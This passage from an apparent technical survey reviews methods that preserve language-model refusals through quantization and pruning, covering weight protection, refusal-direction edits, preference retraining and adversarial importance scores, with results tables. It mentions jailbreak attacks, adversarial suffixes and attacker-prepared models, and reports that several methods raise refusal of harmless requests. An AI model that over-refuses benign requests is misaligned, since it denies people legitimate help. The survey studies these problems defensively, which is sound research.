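| 1% | 4.12 | 4.24 |
| 3% | 4.36 | 4.72 |
| 20% | 6.40 | 7.40 |
| 60% | 11.20 | 12.20 |

Protecting 1–3% of the weights would therefore take little extra storage, and even less if they are kept at 8 bits. *WINDQuant* (2026), a method that assigns different precision to different parts of a model, mainly protects 2–3% of weights this way. With 3% at 8 bits and the rest at 4, the average is 4.12 bits per weight, not counting the storage needed to record the protected weights' positions. But *WINDQuant* chooses those weights by magnitude and activation, as AWQ does, and has no safety score.

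Critical Weight Protection has only been tested with far larger shares of the weights protected. At 60%, the model takes 11.2 bits per weight, 40% more than an 8-bit model. A developer with room for 11 bits per weight would do better with FP8 or LLM.int8(), the 8-bit methods that changed safety only slightly in the same study and need no safety score. A protected model takes less memory than an 8-bit model only if less than a third of its weights are protected, and 20% is the only tested share below that limit.

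Protecting some weights from pruning means removing more of the others. To reach 50% sparsity with 3% of the weights exempt, a developer has to prune 51.5% of the rest (50 out of 97). With 20% exempt, the figure is 62.5%. Protection often displaces fewer weights than it exempts, because ordinary scores would have kept many of the exempt weights anyway. If they would have kept half of the 3%, the developer has to prune only 1.5% of the model's weights in place of the protected ones.

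### Restoring weights after pruning

A developer can also prune first and then restore a few of the deleted weights, instead of reserving places in advance. *Hierarchical Safety Realignment* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2025) does this for models that handle images and text. The method first looks for attention heads that matter for safety. It nearly switches off one head at a time, by multiplying one of its weight matrices by a very small number, and measures how far the model's internal activations on harmful requests rotate. The heads whose suppression causes the largest rotation count as safety-critical.

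Within those heads, they use Wanda, SparseGPT or SNIP to score the weights on refusals of harmful requests and again on ordinary answers. They restore a deleted weight if it ranks high on refusals and just below the cutoff on ordinary answers. At 50% sparsity, one of their settings restores deleted weights that rank in the top 35% on refusals and between 50% and 70% from the top on ordinary answers. A weight in the top 20% on refusals but 80% from the top on ordinary answers stays deleted, even though it is the kind of weight the original hypothesis is about.

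The table shows the average ASR on two sets of harmful requests with images, SafeBench and Ch3Ef, after Wanda removed half the weights.

| Model | Original | Pruned | Restored | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1.9% | 14.5% | 11.0% | 27% |
| Qwen2-VL | 6.8% | 22.2% | 16.8% | 35% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 14.7% | 17.6% | 14.6% | 104% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 15.3% | 18.1% | 17.1% | 37% |
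| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3 | 12.9% | 17.7% | 17.0% | 15% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 2.7% | 9.0% | 7.9% | 17% |

The method restores very few weights, about 2 to 180 of every million that Wanda deleted, or roughly 7,000 for Qwen2.5-VL. The improvements for the two Qwen models are large enough to take seriously. On Qwen2-VL, for example, unsafe answers fell by about 53 out of 968, whereas on LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3 they fell by only seven.

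The full recovery of LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral is less impressive than it looks. Li, Yi and colleagues tried a range of settings on this model, and their main results use the one that gave the lowest ASR on the same two test sets. With other settings, the method recovered between a third and nine tenths of the loss.

The choice of pruning method mattered more than restoration. On Qwen2.5-VL, SparseGPT left an ASR of 3.1% without restoration, compared with 11.0% for Wanda after restoration. SparseGPT lowered average utility by about 1.3 points. SNIP left an ASR of 6.4%, which restoration reduced to 4.2%.

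The restored weights also don't seem to be specific to safety. When Wanda removed 60% of Qwen2-VL's weights, restoration lowered the ASR only from 27.1% to 25.6% but raised average utility from 48% to 63%. Under the 2:4 pattern, restoration recovered about a fifth of the lost safety in each Qwen model and also raised utility.

Restoring weights only in attention heads may limit how much safety the method can recover. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) transplanted weights from models with safety training into their counterparts without it. Across two pairs of models and four tests, the MLP weights brought back at least 2.7 times as much refusal as the attention weights. Transplanting more MLP blocks sometimes reduced refusal, so weights that each score high may not work well together.

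In a small test on text-only models pruned with Wanda, restoration lowered the ASR from 6% to 4% for Qwen 2.5 7B and from 23% to 19% for Llama 3.1 8B. The test used 100 requests, so Qwen gave two more safe answers and Llama gave four more. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell by about one percentage point in both models.

A fixed set of protected weights takes up room in the pruned model on every request, although few requests call for a refusal. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) avoids this by choosing what to prune separately for each prompt. If a quick first pass suggests that the prompt is harmful, the method exempts from pruning the structures it has identified as critical for refusal. Refusal rates were up to 50% higher than with an otherwise similar method that used the same amount of computation. The whole model has to stay in memory because different prompts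 use different parts of it. If the first pass misses a disguised harmful request, the method does not protect the refusal structures.

### Deleting the weights behind unsafe answers

The opposite approach is to remove weights that help to produce harmful text. Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, first collect a model's own safe and unsafe answers and pick 32 varied examples of each. They compute Wanda scores for both groups, counting only the tokens of the response, and divide one by the other:

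$$I_{ij}=\frac{|W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert X_j^{\text{unsafe}}\rVert}{|W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert X_j^{\text{safe}}\rVert+\epsilon}\approx\frac{\lVert X_j^{\text{unsafe}}\rVert}{\lVert X_j^{\text{safe}}\rVert}$$

The constant $\epsilon$ only prevents division by zero. When it is negligible, the weight cancels out, so every weight on the same input feature gets nearly the same score. The method therefore gives high scores to input features that are more active in unsafe answers than in safe ones. A feature that is rarely active on ordinary text can score as high as any other, because the ratio does not depend on how often the feature is active overall.

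Si and colleagues delete the top-scoring 10% of the weights in one component at a time, recalculate the scores, and repeat until they have removed about 3% of the model. They search over several orders of deletion and keep the versions that still predict safe answers well but predict unsafe ones badly. The table compares results before and after deletion for unsafe answers to HarmBench (a set of harmful requests), over-refusal of harmless requests that look suspicious, and general answers, which a judge model scores out of 10.

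| Model | Unsafe answers | Over-refusal | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 22.8% → 1.2% | 22.7% → 46.0% | 8.1 → 7.1 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 20.7% → 3.8% | 21.0% → 41.0% | 8.1 → 7.1 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 24.2% → 4.3% | 17.7% → 25.3% | 8.8 → 7.7 |
| Mistral Small | 15.8% → 3.8% | 16.3% → 24.3% | 8.9 → 8.1 |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 8.0% → 0.7% | 40.2% → 43.0% | 7.4 → 7.0 |
| Gemma 7B | 5.7% → 1.0% | 42.5% → 65.0% | 7.4 → 6.5 |
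| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 20.2% → 3.7% | 43.0% → 24.3% | 8.6 → 7.1 |

Unsafe answers fell sharply in every model, but over-refusal rose in all but one. On Mistral 7B, over-refusal doubled and the refusal rate on harmful requests went from 56% to 93%, which means much of the improvement came from refusing more requests of all kinds. Qwen did better, with far fewer unsafe answers and almost no increase in over-refusal. The fine-tuned Llama improved on both measures, which a general shift towards refusal can't explain.

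Utility fell by about one point out of ten, which Si and colleagues describe as minimal but is substantial for deleting 3% of the weights. The largest LLaMA model lost little when Wanda removed half of its weights. The reported unsafe rates may also be too low, because any answer that contains a listed phrase such as "illegal" or "unethical" counts as safe.

The result on the 8-bit model shows that this kind of pruning can follow quantization. Si and colleagues did not combine it with heavy pruning. Deleting more weights could only make the harmful answer harder to produce, and would not bring back a refusal that compression had already destroyed.

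### Protection against other kinds of harm

The main objection to all these scores, as with calibration on refusals, is that they may protect safety behaviour only on the kinds of request used to compute them. AdvBench requests are short and blunt, so a weight that the model needs to refuse a disguised request may score low and get rounded or deleted.

The earlier finding that different collections of harmful requests yield different sets of weights supports this objection. Identifying whole neurons instead of single weights doesn't help much. When Li, Su and colleagues did this with ten collections, the resulting sets had an overlap of 0.48–0.62, which fell to 0.14–0.19 after they removed neurons that also mattered for ordinary answers. Critical Weight Protection makes a similar subtraction, so its choice of weights may depend heavily on AdvBench.

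The three main methods in this section were at least tested on data other than the sets used to compute their scores. Si and colleagues provide the strongest evidence. On a second collection of harmful questions, unsafe answers from Mistral 7B fell from 188 to 9, with large reductions across 11 categories of harm. They also computed scores for a LLaVA model from text alone, and its unsafe answers to requests with images fell from 17.1% to 2.0%, though over-refusal rose from 17.0% to 26.3%. Li, Yi and colleagues found smaller gains. Averaged over their six models, the ASR on Ch3Ef fell by 3.4 to 3.8 points for discrimination, toxicity and harm, and by less than 2.3 points in the other categories.

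However, a different test set may still cover the same harms as the scoring data. Si and colleagues checked that HarmBench shares no near-duplicates with their scoring prompts, but they compared wording, and two requests can be worded differently and still be for the same thing. The gains on new collections could also come from the model refusing more in general, which would cover unseen harms but increase over-refusal. A stricter test would leave one category, such as fraud, out of the scoring data and then measure how often the model refuses fraud requests and harmless questions about money.

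A developer could also score the weights on several collections separately and protect every weight that ranks high on any of them. The overlap figures suggest that this would take little extra memory. If ten sets each hold 1% of the weights and have an overlap of 0.18, as in one of the SNIP comparisons by Li, Su and colleagues, together they cover at most 3.8% of the model. Keeping them at 16 bits would raise the average from 4 bits per weight to about 4.5, not counting the storage needed to record their positions.

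## Changing the compression objective, or repairing the model afterwards

A compression method that protects the highest-scoring weights still has the same objective, which is to keep outputs close to the original model's on the calibration text. A developer can instead add safety to the objective, or compress the model as usual and then repair it.

### Contrastive Alignment Quantization

Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, change the objective. They quantize both weights and activations to 4 bits, which does far more damage than quantizing weights alone. In this setting, GPTQ raises the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B from 7.2 to 60.8. Newer methods therefore insert a matrix $T$ and its inverse into each layer before rounding:

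$$WX=(WT)(T^{-1}X)$$

$T$ and its inverse would cancel out if nothing were rounded, but with rounding, a good $T$ spreads out the extreme values that would otherwise widen the step size. AWQ's scaling is the special case in which $T$ only stretches single channels. OSTQuant, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, learns $T$ by keeping the quantized model's predictions close to the original's. Contrastive Alignment Quantization learns the same kind of $T$ with a different loss, then uses GPTQ for the rounding.

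The loss compares the next-token probabilities of the quantized model ($p_Q$), the safety-trained chat model ($p_{FT}$) and the pretrained model that the chat model was made from ($p_{PT}$).

$$L=\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{FT}\,\|\,p_Q\big)_{S_{\text{top}}}-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{PT}\,\|\,p_Q\big)_{S_{\text{diff}}},\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

KL is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The first term moves the quantized model closer to the chat model, using the 500 tokens to which the chat model gives the highest probability. The second term moves it away from the pretrained model, using the 500 tokens on which the chat model and the pretrained model differ most. Within each set, the method rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Wee and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.75.

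Suppose a harmful request can have only three first words, so both sets contain all three:

| Model | "Sorry" | "Sure" | "The" | Pull term | Push term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 1.20 | −0.90 |
| Pretrained model | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.37 | 0 | 1.37 |
| Quantized A | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.79 | −0.56 |
| Quantized B | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 1.00 | −0.71 |
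| Quantized C | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 2.60 | −1.80 |

A and B are equally far from the chat model, so the pull term is the same for both. The push term makes B score better, because A's error makes "Sure" more likely, as it is in the pretrained model.

Model C has a lower loss than the chat model itself. With $\alpha=1$ and the whole vocabulary, the loss keeps falling as the probability of "Sure" approaches zero, so Wee and colleagues are wrong to state that it is lowest when the quantized model matches the chat model exactly. When they tested that version, perplexity rose to about 69,000, but it stayed at 8.4 when the push was restricted to 500 tokens. Overshooting is also harder when only $T$ can change, since $T$ has no effect apart from rounding. But the loss still rewards a model for refusing more than the original, so over-refusal needs to be tested, which Wee and colleagues didn't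 do.

Their main safety measure is accuracy on SafetyBench, a set of 11,435 multiple-choice questions:

| Model | Pretrained | Chat model, 16-bit | OSTQuant | Contrastive Alignment Quantization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.3 | 62.6 | 57.5 | 60.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 42.7 | 50.0 | 48.9 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2 7B | 61.9 | 69.4 | 66.5 | 66.8 |

On Llama 3.1, the new loss function recovered about half of what OSTQuant lost. The largest gain was on questions about privacy and property, from 50.0% to 58.4%. The score on questions about illegal activities, which are closer to the subject of refusals, rose from 51.3% to 54.1%. On the other two models, the gains of 0.8 and 0.3 points were smaller than the accompanying drops on standard tasks (1.1 and 0.6 points).

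The Llama 3.1 result may also slightly overstate the benefit of the push. Wee and colleagues tried several values of $\alpha$ and several token set sizes on this model, and their main results use the combination with the best SafetyBench score. The other combinations scored between 57.0% and 59.7%, compared with 57.5% without the push.

SafetyBench measures what a model knows about safety, not whether it refuses. The pretrained Qwen2 scored 61.9% and Llama 2 chat only 50.0%, although Llama 2 chat refused nearly every plain request in Wei and colleagues' tests. Wee and colleagues tested refusal only on Qwen2, where they report that their method gave the best combination of SafetyBench accuracy and resistance to AdvBench attacks.

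The method calibrates on 128 samples from WikiText and gets its safety signal from the difference between two models. If this were enough to preserve refusal, compression would not require collecting harmful requests. But encyclopedia articles give a model almost no occasion to refuse, so the tokens on which the two models differ probably reflect tone and format more than safety. Applying the same loss to harmful requests would show how much the choice of text matters.

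### Pushing harmful requests towards refusal

*Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) is meant to repair, during quantization, chat models that have lost refusals through later fine-tuning. Its loss uses harmful requests and treats them differently from harmless ones.

They first train a simple linear classifier on each layer of the original chat model, using 500 harmful and 500 harmless examples. A layer's activation $h$ falls on the harmful side if $w\cdot h+b$ is positive. They then quantize the fine-tuned model with this loss, where hats mark quantized values:

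$$L=\begin{cases}\lVert Wh-\widehat W\hat h\rVert^2 & \text{for a harmless request}\\[2pt] \lambda\log\!\big(1+e^{-(w\cdot\hat h+b)}\big) & \text{for a harmful request}\end{cases}$$

The first line is the usual layer error. The second line does not depend on the original output, and it falls as the activation moves further onto the harmful side. Quantization always introduces some error, and this loss favours errors that have little effect on harmless requests and make harmful ones easier to recognise.

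In one test, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on instructions of which 10% were harmful. The ASR was 44.2% without the repair and 8.7% with the repair and 8-bit quantization. Accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell from 48.3% to 47.8%. With 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, the ASR was 13.6%. With both at 4 bits, the ASR was 2.9%, but accuracy fell to 28.4% and the text became less coherent, so Tan and colleagues dismiss the low ASR as meaningless.

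The quantization step needs only 150 harmful requests and 50 harmless ones, with no written refusals. This is some evidence that harmful requests can be enough without example refusals, at least when the loss sets a target for their activations. However, the experiments only repair damage from fine-tuning, so they don't show how much refusal the method would recover after damage from rounding. They also don't measure over-refusal, which could increase if the method moves the activations of harmless questions that sound dangerous to the harmful side too.

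### Q-resafe: preference training after quantization

*Q-resafe* starts from a model that someone has already quantized and trains it to answer like the original:

1. Give each calibration prompt to both models. Label the original model's answer as preferred ($y_w$) and the quantized model's answer as rejected ($y_l$).
2. Score the weights with SNIP on the calibration set and mark the top 60% as safety-critical.
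3. Train a correction to the weights that makes the preferred answers more likely relative to the rejected ones, changing only marked weights.
4. Repeat the scoring every 1,000 training steps, because the ranking shifts as the weights change.
5. Round the correction to the model's own precision and add it.

The training loss is that of direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train on pairs of answers:

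$$L=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_Q(y_w|x)}{\pi_{Q_0}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_Q(y_l|x)}{\pi_{Q_0}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_Q$ is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, $\pi_{Q_0}$ is the same probability before training, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to changes in these probabilities. At the start, both fractions are 1 and the loss is $\log 2$. The loss falls as training raises the probability of the original model's answer relative to that of the quantized model's answer. If both models refuse a request in the same words, the pair contributes no gradient, so training concentrates on prompts where quantization changed the answer.

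The table gives the ASR at 4 bits. AQLM, LLM-QAT and QLoRA are quantization methods that include some training on the calibration set. The "obedience" set contains ten examples that train the model to follow any instruction.

| Model (ASR before quantization) | Calibration set | AQLM | LLM-QAT | QLoRA | Q-resafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (0.3%) | Ordinary conversations | 18.5% | 16.9% | 42.3% | 1.8% |
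| | Obedience | 75.5% | 82.9% | 83.4% | 13.6% |
| | Ten harmful answers | 77.4% | 71.2% | 85.3% | 13.5% |
| Gemma 7B (9.2%) | Ordinary conversations | 25.3% | 20.7% | 39.4% | 10.1% |
| | Obedience | 69.9% | 68.4% | 68.6% | 14.7% |
| | Ten harmful answers | 55.4% | 52.9% | 61.3% | 10.4% |

Q-resafe comes close to the original attack success rate (ASR) when the calibration set is harmless. With the obedience and harmful sets, however, most of the damage comes from training on bad examples. Fine-tuning the uncompressed Llama 2 on these sets raised its ASR to 68.2% and 50.0%, respectively.

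Q-resafe also lowered the ASR of Llama 2 after three methods that involve no training: from 19.2% to 5.2% for LLM.int8(), from 23.9% to 5.5% for NF4, and from 35.2% to 6.0% for FP4, another 4-bit format. It isn't clear how much of this was repair. For quantizers without training, the safety test normally varies how the model samples its answers, and in that test even the uncompressed Llama 2 had an ASR of 18% to 30%. If the three figures come from it, LLM.int8() may have done no damage at all. (For AWQ, Q-resafe skips the preference training and keeps high-scoring weights at 16 bits, a form of the mixed-precision protection discussed earlier.)

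The preference training seems to account for most of the effect, and the choice of weights for very little. These are the results for Llama 2 at 4 bits with different shares of the weights allowed to change. MT-Bench scores the quality of ordinary answers out of 10.

| Share of weights updated | ASR | MT-Bench | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.6% | 7.3 | 2.1 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 7.1 | 1.2 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 6.8 | 0.8 |
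| 20% | 13.9% | 6.6 | 0.5 |
| None | 42.2% | 6.4 | – |

Q-resafe updates only safety-critical weights to preserve the model's general ability, but updating every weight gave the lowest ASR and the best answers, so the restriction only saves computing time. Ordinary DPO without the restriction also did as well as Q-resafe on models quantized with LLM-QAT (1.5% against 1.6%) and QLoRA (2.4% for both). No experiment updated a random 60% of the weights, so the results don't show whether choosing weights by SNIP score matters.

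It is also unknown whether scoring the weights again during training helps. In the obedience and harmful tests, training on ten examples for ten epochs takes at most 100 steps, so it would have ended long before the second scoring.

The patched Llama 2 scored 7.1 on MT-Bench, above the original's 6.65, so the training did more than undo the effects of rounding. It might also have made the model refuse more than the original did, which would explain some of the fall in ASR. *Q-resafe* doesn't report over-refusal.

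### Restoring the refusal direction

Chhabra and Khalili, who found that pruning often moves the refusal direction, propose a repair that needs no training. They take the refusal direction $r$ of the original model, go to the layer it came from, and edit the two matrices there that write the outputs of the attention and MLP parts:

$$W_{\text{new}}=W+\alpha\,r\,r^{\top}W$$

If a matrix used to output $y$, it now outputs $y+\alpha\,r\,(r\cdot y)$. For example, let $r=(3,4)$, $\alpha=0.02$ and $y=(2,1)$. Then $r\cdot y=10$, and the new output is $(2.6,\,1.8)$. The component along $r$ has grown from 2 to 3, and the component perpendicular to $r$ hasn't changed.

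The edit therefore amplifies whatever the layer already writes along the refusal direction. It can't help if the layer no longer writes anything along that direction after pruning. If the layer writes in the opposite direction on harmless requests, the edit amplifies that too, which could limit over-refusal.

Chhabra and Khalili report relative changes in ASR, with a largest reduction of 41%. The table converts their results for Llama 2 7B into approximate absolute rates:

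| Pruned model | Plain requests | Adversarial suffix | Altered sampling, without markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, not pruned | 16% | 9% | 27% |
| Wanda on ordinary instructions | 17% → 14% | 24% → 14% | 32% → 28% |
| Wanda on refusals | 17% → 10% | 13% → 11% | 26% → 22% |
| Magnitude | 60% → 48% | 35% → 30% | 50% → 51% |

For the model pruned with Wanda and calibrated on ordinary instructions, the edit undid about two thirds of the increase in vulnerability to suffixes. Calibrating on refusals had about the same effect. After magnitude pruning, which did much more damage, most of the loss remained and one result got slightly worse.

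The figures for Llama 3 are less reliable. One of them is an 18.4% reduction on plain requests, but the model had answered only one of the 100 requests (an ASR of 1%), and a count of one can't fall by 18.4%.

Accuracy on five standard tasks changed by at most two points. The added term has almost no zeros, so the two edited matrices are no longer sparse, but they hold only about 1% of the weights in Llama 2 7B.

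Chhabra and Khalili did not check whether amplifying a random direction would help as much. *SafeStart* (2026) includes a similar control for two mixture-of-experts models run with fewer experts per token than usual. Using fewer experts changed the first token of the answer. The refusal direction mediated this change, and restoring random directions did not reverse it.

Chhabra and Khalili applied the edit only to pruned models. In Kadadekar's quantized models, refusal collapsed although the refusal direction barely changed. The edit might also work on models like these, because amplification would make up for a weaker signal along that direction.

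It might not be enough when quantization adds large errors along the refusal direction. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) applies 3-bit rounding to the stored results that attention reuses from earlier tokens. At one layer, the error along the refusal direction was 7.50 in Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.91 in Mistral 7B. Most of this gap reflects Qwen's larger overall error (131.7 against 29.2), which affected much more than the refusal direction.

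### Retraining after removing whole blocks

Dhoka and colleagues found that deleting whole transformer blocks sharply reduced refusal in the small models they tested. A model pruned this way usually needs some retraining, for which they used six pools of data: structured output, function calling, instruction following, mathematics, general instructions and safety. The safety pool mixed harmful requests with harmless ones, and the unpruned model wrote the answers for every pool. One retraining run used a million tokens.

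They compared an equal split of the tokens between pools with splits planned from 21 short trial runs, which were used to estimate which pools would raise the scores most. The table shows how often the retrained models refused 100 unsafe and 100 harmless prompts. Some of the rates for unsafe prompts are calculated from the reported average of the two kinds of success.

| Model | Split of the data | Unsafe prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
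|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Equal | 89% | 16% |
| | Planned | 65% | 9% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Equal | 99% | 59% |
| | Planned, no safety data | 50% | 6% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | Equal | 75% | 21% |
| | Planned | 43% | 8% |
| OLMo 2 1B | Equal | 79% | 16% |
| | Planned | 83% | 16% |

In three of the four models, the refusal rates for unsafe and harmless prompts rose or fell together, most clearly in the Qwen model. Retraining with an equal split made it refuse harmless prompts as well as unsafe ones again, because it was copying the over-cautious original model. Without safety data, both rates fell. The gap between them was about 40 points with the equal split and 44 with the planned one, so retraining changed how readily the model refused much more than how well it distinguished unsafe prompts from harmless ones.

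Under the planned split, the gap narrowed by 17 points in Llama and 19 in SmolLM2, which is a real loss. Part of Llama's loss may have occurred because the planned version also trained only the last three blocks, instead of small corrections throughout the model.

Longer retraining did not solve the problem. With 4.48 million tokens split equally, Qwen still refused 52% of harmless prompts. The extra tokens mostly improved its performance in mathematics.

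### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Data | Compute | Other models needed | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive Alignment Quantization | 128 Wikipedia samples | 26 minutes on one A100 GPU (7B model) | Chat model and its pretrained version | Behaviour that the calibration text never triggers |
| Q-realign | 200 requests, plus 1,000 examples for the classifiers | About 40 minutes on one RTX 4090 GPU (7B) | Chat model before fine-tuning | Disguised requests that the classifiers take for harmless |
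| Q-resafe | Prompts, answered by both models | 1.2 GPU-hours (7B) | Original chat model | Losses that don't appear in answers to those prompts |
| Restoring the refusal direction | 160 harmful and 160 harmless requests | A search for the direction, no training | Original chat model | Damage outside the refusal direction |
| Retraining | 1 million tokens or more | 239 to 371 training updates per million tokens (1–2B) | Original model, to write the answers | Kinds of request missing from the safety pool |

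Only Contrastive Alignment Quantization needs the pretrained model, so it can't be used when a developer has released just the chat version. Q-resafe has the largest measured reductions in ASR after quantization, and restoring the refusal direction is the easiest method to try on a pruned model. But no study has compared the five methods on the same compressed model, and only Dhoka and colleagues measured over-refusal.

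## Importance scores that take adversaries into account

The safety scores described so far are computed mostly from plainly worded harmful requests, so they may undervalue weights that matter mainly for disguised ones. One aim is to preserve the weights that matter on adversarial inputs. A separate problem is choosing which weights to preserve when an attacker has prepared the model with the compression method in mind.

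### Learning scores on attacks

Research on adversarial inputs began with image classifiers, which can misclassify a picture after tiny changes to its pixels. The usual defence is adversarial training, which searches for the changes that raise the loss most and trains the network on the altered images. Developers then pruned these networks by magnitude, as they would any others. Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *HYDRA*, argued that the adversarial loss itself should decide which weights to delete:

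$$\min_{s}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\;L\big(w\odot m(s),\;x+\delta,\;y\big)$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to image $x$, and $\epsilon$ limits how far any pixel can move. The mask $m(s)$ is 1 for the weights with the highest scores $s$ and 0 for the rest. HYDRA works in four steps:

1. Train the network adversarially, then freeze its weights.
2. Give each weight a starting score proportional to its own value.
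3. Run altered images through the network using only the top-scoring weights, and adjust all the scores to reduce the loss. Repeat for 20 passes over the data.
4. Delete the low scorers and retrain the remaining weights adversarially.

Each adjustment in step 3 is proportional to the weight times its gradient, the same product SNIP uses. SNIP computes this product once, on the intact network, while HYDRA recomputes it as the selection changes, so a removed weight can be restored if the network turns out to need it.

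The table shows a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Before pruning, the network had 82.7% accuracy on ordinary images and 51.9% on attacked ones.

| Weights removed | Magnitude, ordinary images | HYDRA, ordinary images | Magnitude, attacked images | HYDRA, attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78.8% | 80.5% | 47.7% | 49.5% |
| 95% | 76.7% | 78.9% | 45.2% | 48.7% |
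| 99% | 63.2% | 73.2% | 34.1% | 41.7% |

HYDRA's advantage grew with sparsity but depended on the starting scores. With random starting scores, accuracy on attacked images at 90% sparsity was about 45%, lower than with magnitude pruning. The method also needed about 5,000 images before the learned scores helped much, far more than the 128 sequences that language-model pruning usually uses.

Sehwag and colleagues also pruned a network that had never had adversarial training. Deleting half of its weights by learned scores, with no retraining, raised its accuracy on attacked images from 0% to 43.5%. Deletion alone can therefore add robustness. This makes the jailbreak resistance that Hasan and colleagues saw after light pruning a little more plausible, although Wanda does not choose weights to improve robustness.

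Later tests suggest that HYDRA's advantage depends less on its scores than it first appeared. *Adversarial Pruning* (2024), a survey and benchmark, retested pruned networks with AutoAttack, a strong combination of attacks. On the same type of network at 90% sparsity, HYDRA reached 43.8% and magnitude pruning 35.5%. Magnitude pruning reached 40.1% when it could remove different shares of weights from different layers. Across two networks and three sparsities, this simple change closed about half to four fifths of the gap with HYDRA.

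Learned scores can also be unstable, because many weights score near the cut-off and a small change in their scores alters which ones are kept. *S2AP* (Piras, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) learns scores that keep the loss low even after the most harmful small change to those scores. Applied to HYDRA on one CIFAR-10 network, it raised accuracy on attacked images by 0.5 to 1.3 points, about as much as results varied between runs.

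### From image classifiers to language models

Zheng, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Lottery Tickets for Pre-trained Language Models*, applied a similar idea to BERT, a small language model that they used to classify text. They learned which weights to keep by minimising the loss under small adversarial changes to the input, then retrained the remaining weights. On film reviews, the unpruned model classified 94.1% correctly, but only 7.8% when an attacker could replace words. Ordinary pruning to 20% sparsity lowered accuracy under attack to 3.6%, while pruning with the adversarial loss raised it to 55.2%. Adversarial training without pruning reached 22.6%.

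The gain was much smaller on news articles, from 3.8% to 12.1%. Zheng and colleagues reported the most robust result from the range of sparsities they tried, so both figures may be somewhat too high.

Doing the same for refusals would be harder. A film review has one correct label, and the attacks keep its meaning. A jailbreak can wrap a request in a page of fiction, so no simple limit like $\epsilon$ describes what an attacker may do. Learning the scores would also mean searching for new attacks throughout and storing a trainable score for every weight, which takes 14 GB at 16 bits for a model with 7 billion weights.

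Importance scores computed without any attacks can still improve resistance to them. Si and colleagues deleted weights linked to unsafe answers from Mistral 7B and tested the model against four automated jailbreak methods. The attack success rate ranged from 45.7% to 54.0% before deletion and was 0.7%, 13.5%, 17.5% and 21.8% afterwards. Part of this resistance probably comes from the model's increased over-refusal, described earlier.

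### Taking the worst case instead of the average

An approach that takes less computation is to keep an ordinary score but change how it combines the calibration tokens. For example, the score could use the maximum, which ignores how often a feature is large, or an upper percentile, which lies between the average and the maximum. The table compares these measures for four features, including A and B from the earlier example of rare activation, on the usual sample of 262,144 tokens. The root mean square ranks features in the same order as Wanda's norm.

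| Feature | Activation | Mean | Root mean square | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 on every token | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 20 on one token in 10,000, otherwise 0 | 0.002 | 0.2 | 0 | 20 |
| C | 20 on one token in 50, otherwise 0 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 20 | 20 |
| D | 50 on a single token, otherwise 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.1 | 50 |

The maximum ranks B above A, as a developer worried about rare behaviour would want. But it ranks D highest because of one token, which might be a formatting error on a web page. If the next sample doesn't contain that token, D's maximum drops from 50 to 0.1, while its root mean square drops only from 0.14 to 0.10. The maximum is therefore noisier than the root mean square. More data doesn't solve this, because a larger sample has more chances to include an odd token.

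The 99th percentile is unaffected by D's odd token, but also by anything else that happens on fewer than 1% of tokens. B therefore scores zero, which is worse than under Wanda. A percentile protects refusals only if they make up enough of the calibration set, so it would have to be combined with calibration on refusals.

Most tests of these measures concern general ability, and their results don't favour using the maximum to score individual weights. Sun and colleagues preferred the L2 norm for activations, and *PIP* (2025), another pruning method, found the same when combining gradients. *M-Wanda* (2025), a version of Wanda for multilingual models, lowers the scores of weights whose inputs are rarely active, on the grounds that highly variable but rarely active neurons are noise. If some of those neurons help the model refuse, this correction would worsen the loss of safety behaviour.

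Extreme activations are more useful for comparing whole layers. *PALS* (Jamshidi and Shvets, 2026) prunes Llama 2 7B to 50% sparsity with a Wanda-style score, but lets each layer's sparsity vary by up to five percentage points depending on its activations. Perplexity was 12.92 with equal sparsity, 13.78 with layers ranked by mean activation, 10.96 with the 99th percentile and 10.34 with the maximum. Results varied too much between runs to separate the last two. The method barely helped Llama 3 8B and didn't help Mistral 7B. The baseline also looks weak, since Sun and colleagues got a perplexity of 7.26 with Wanda on the older LLaMA 7B.

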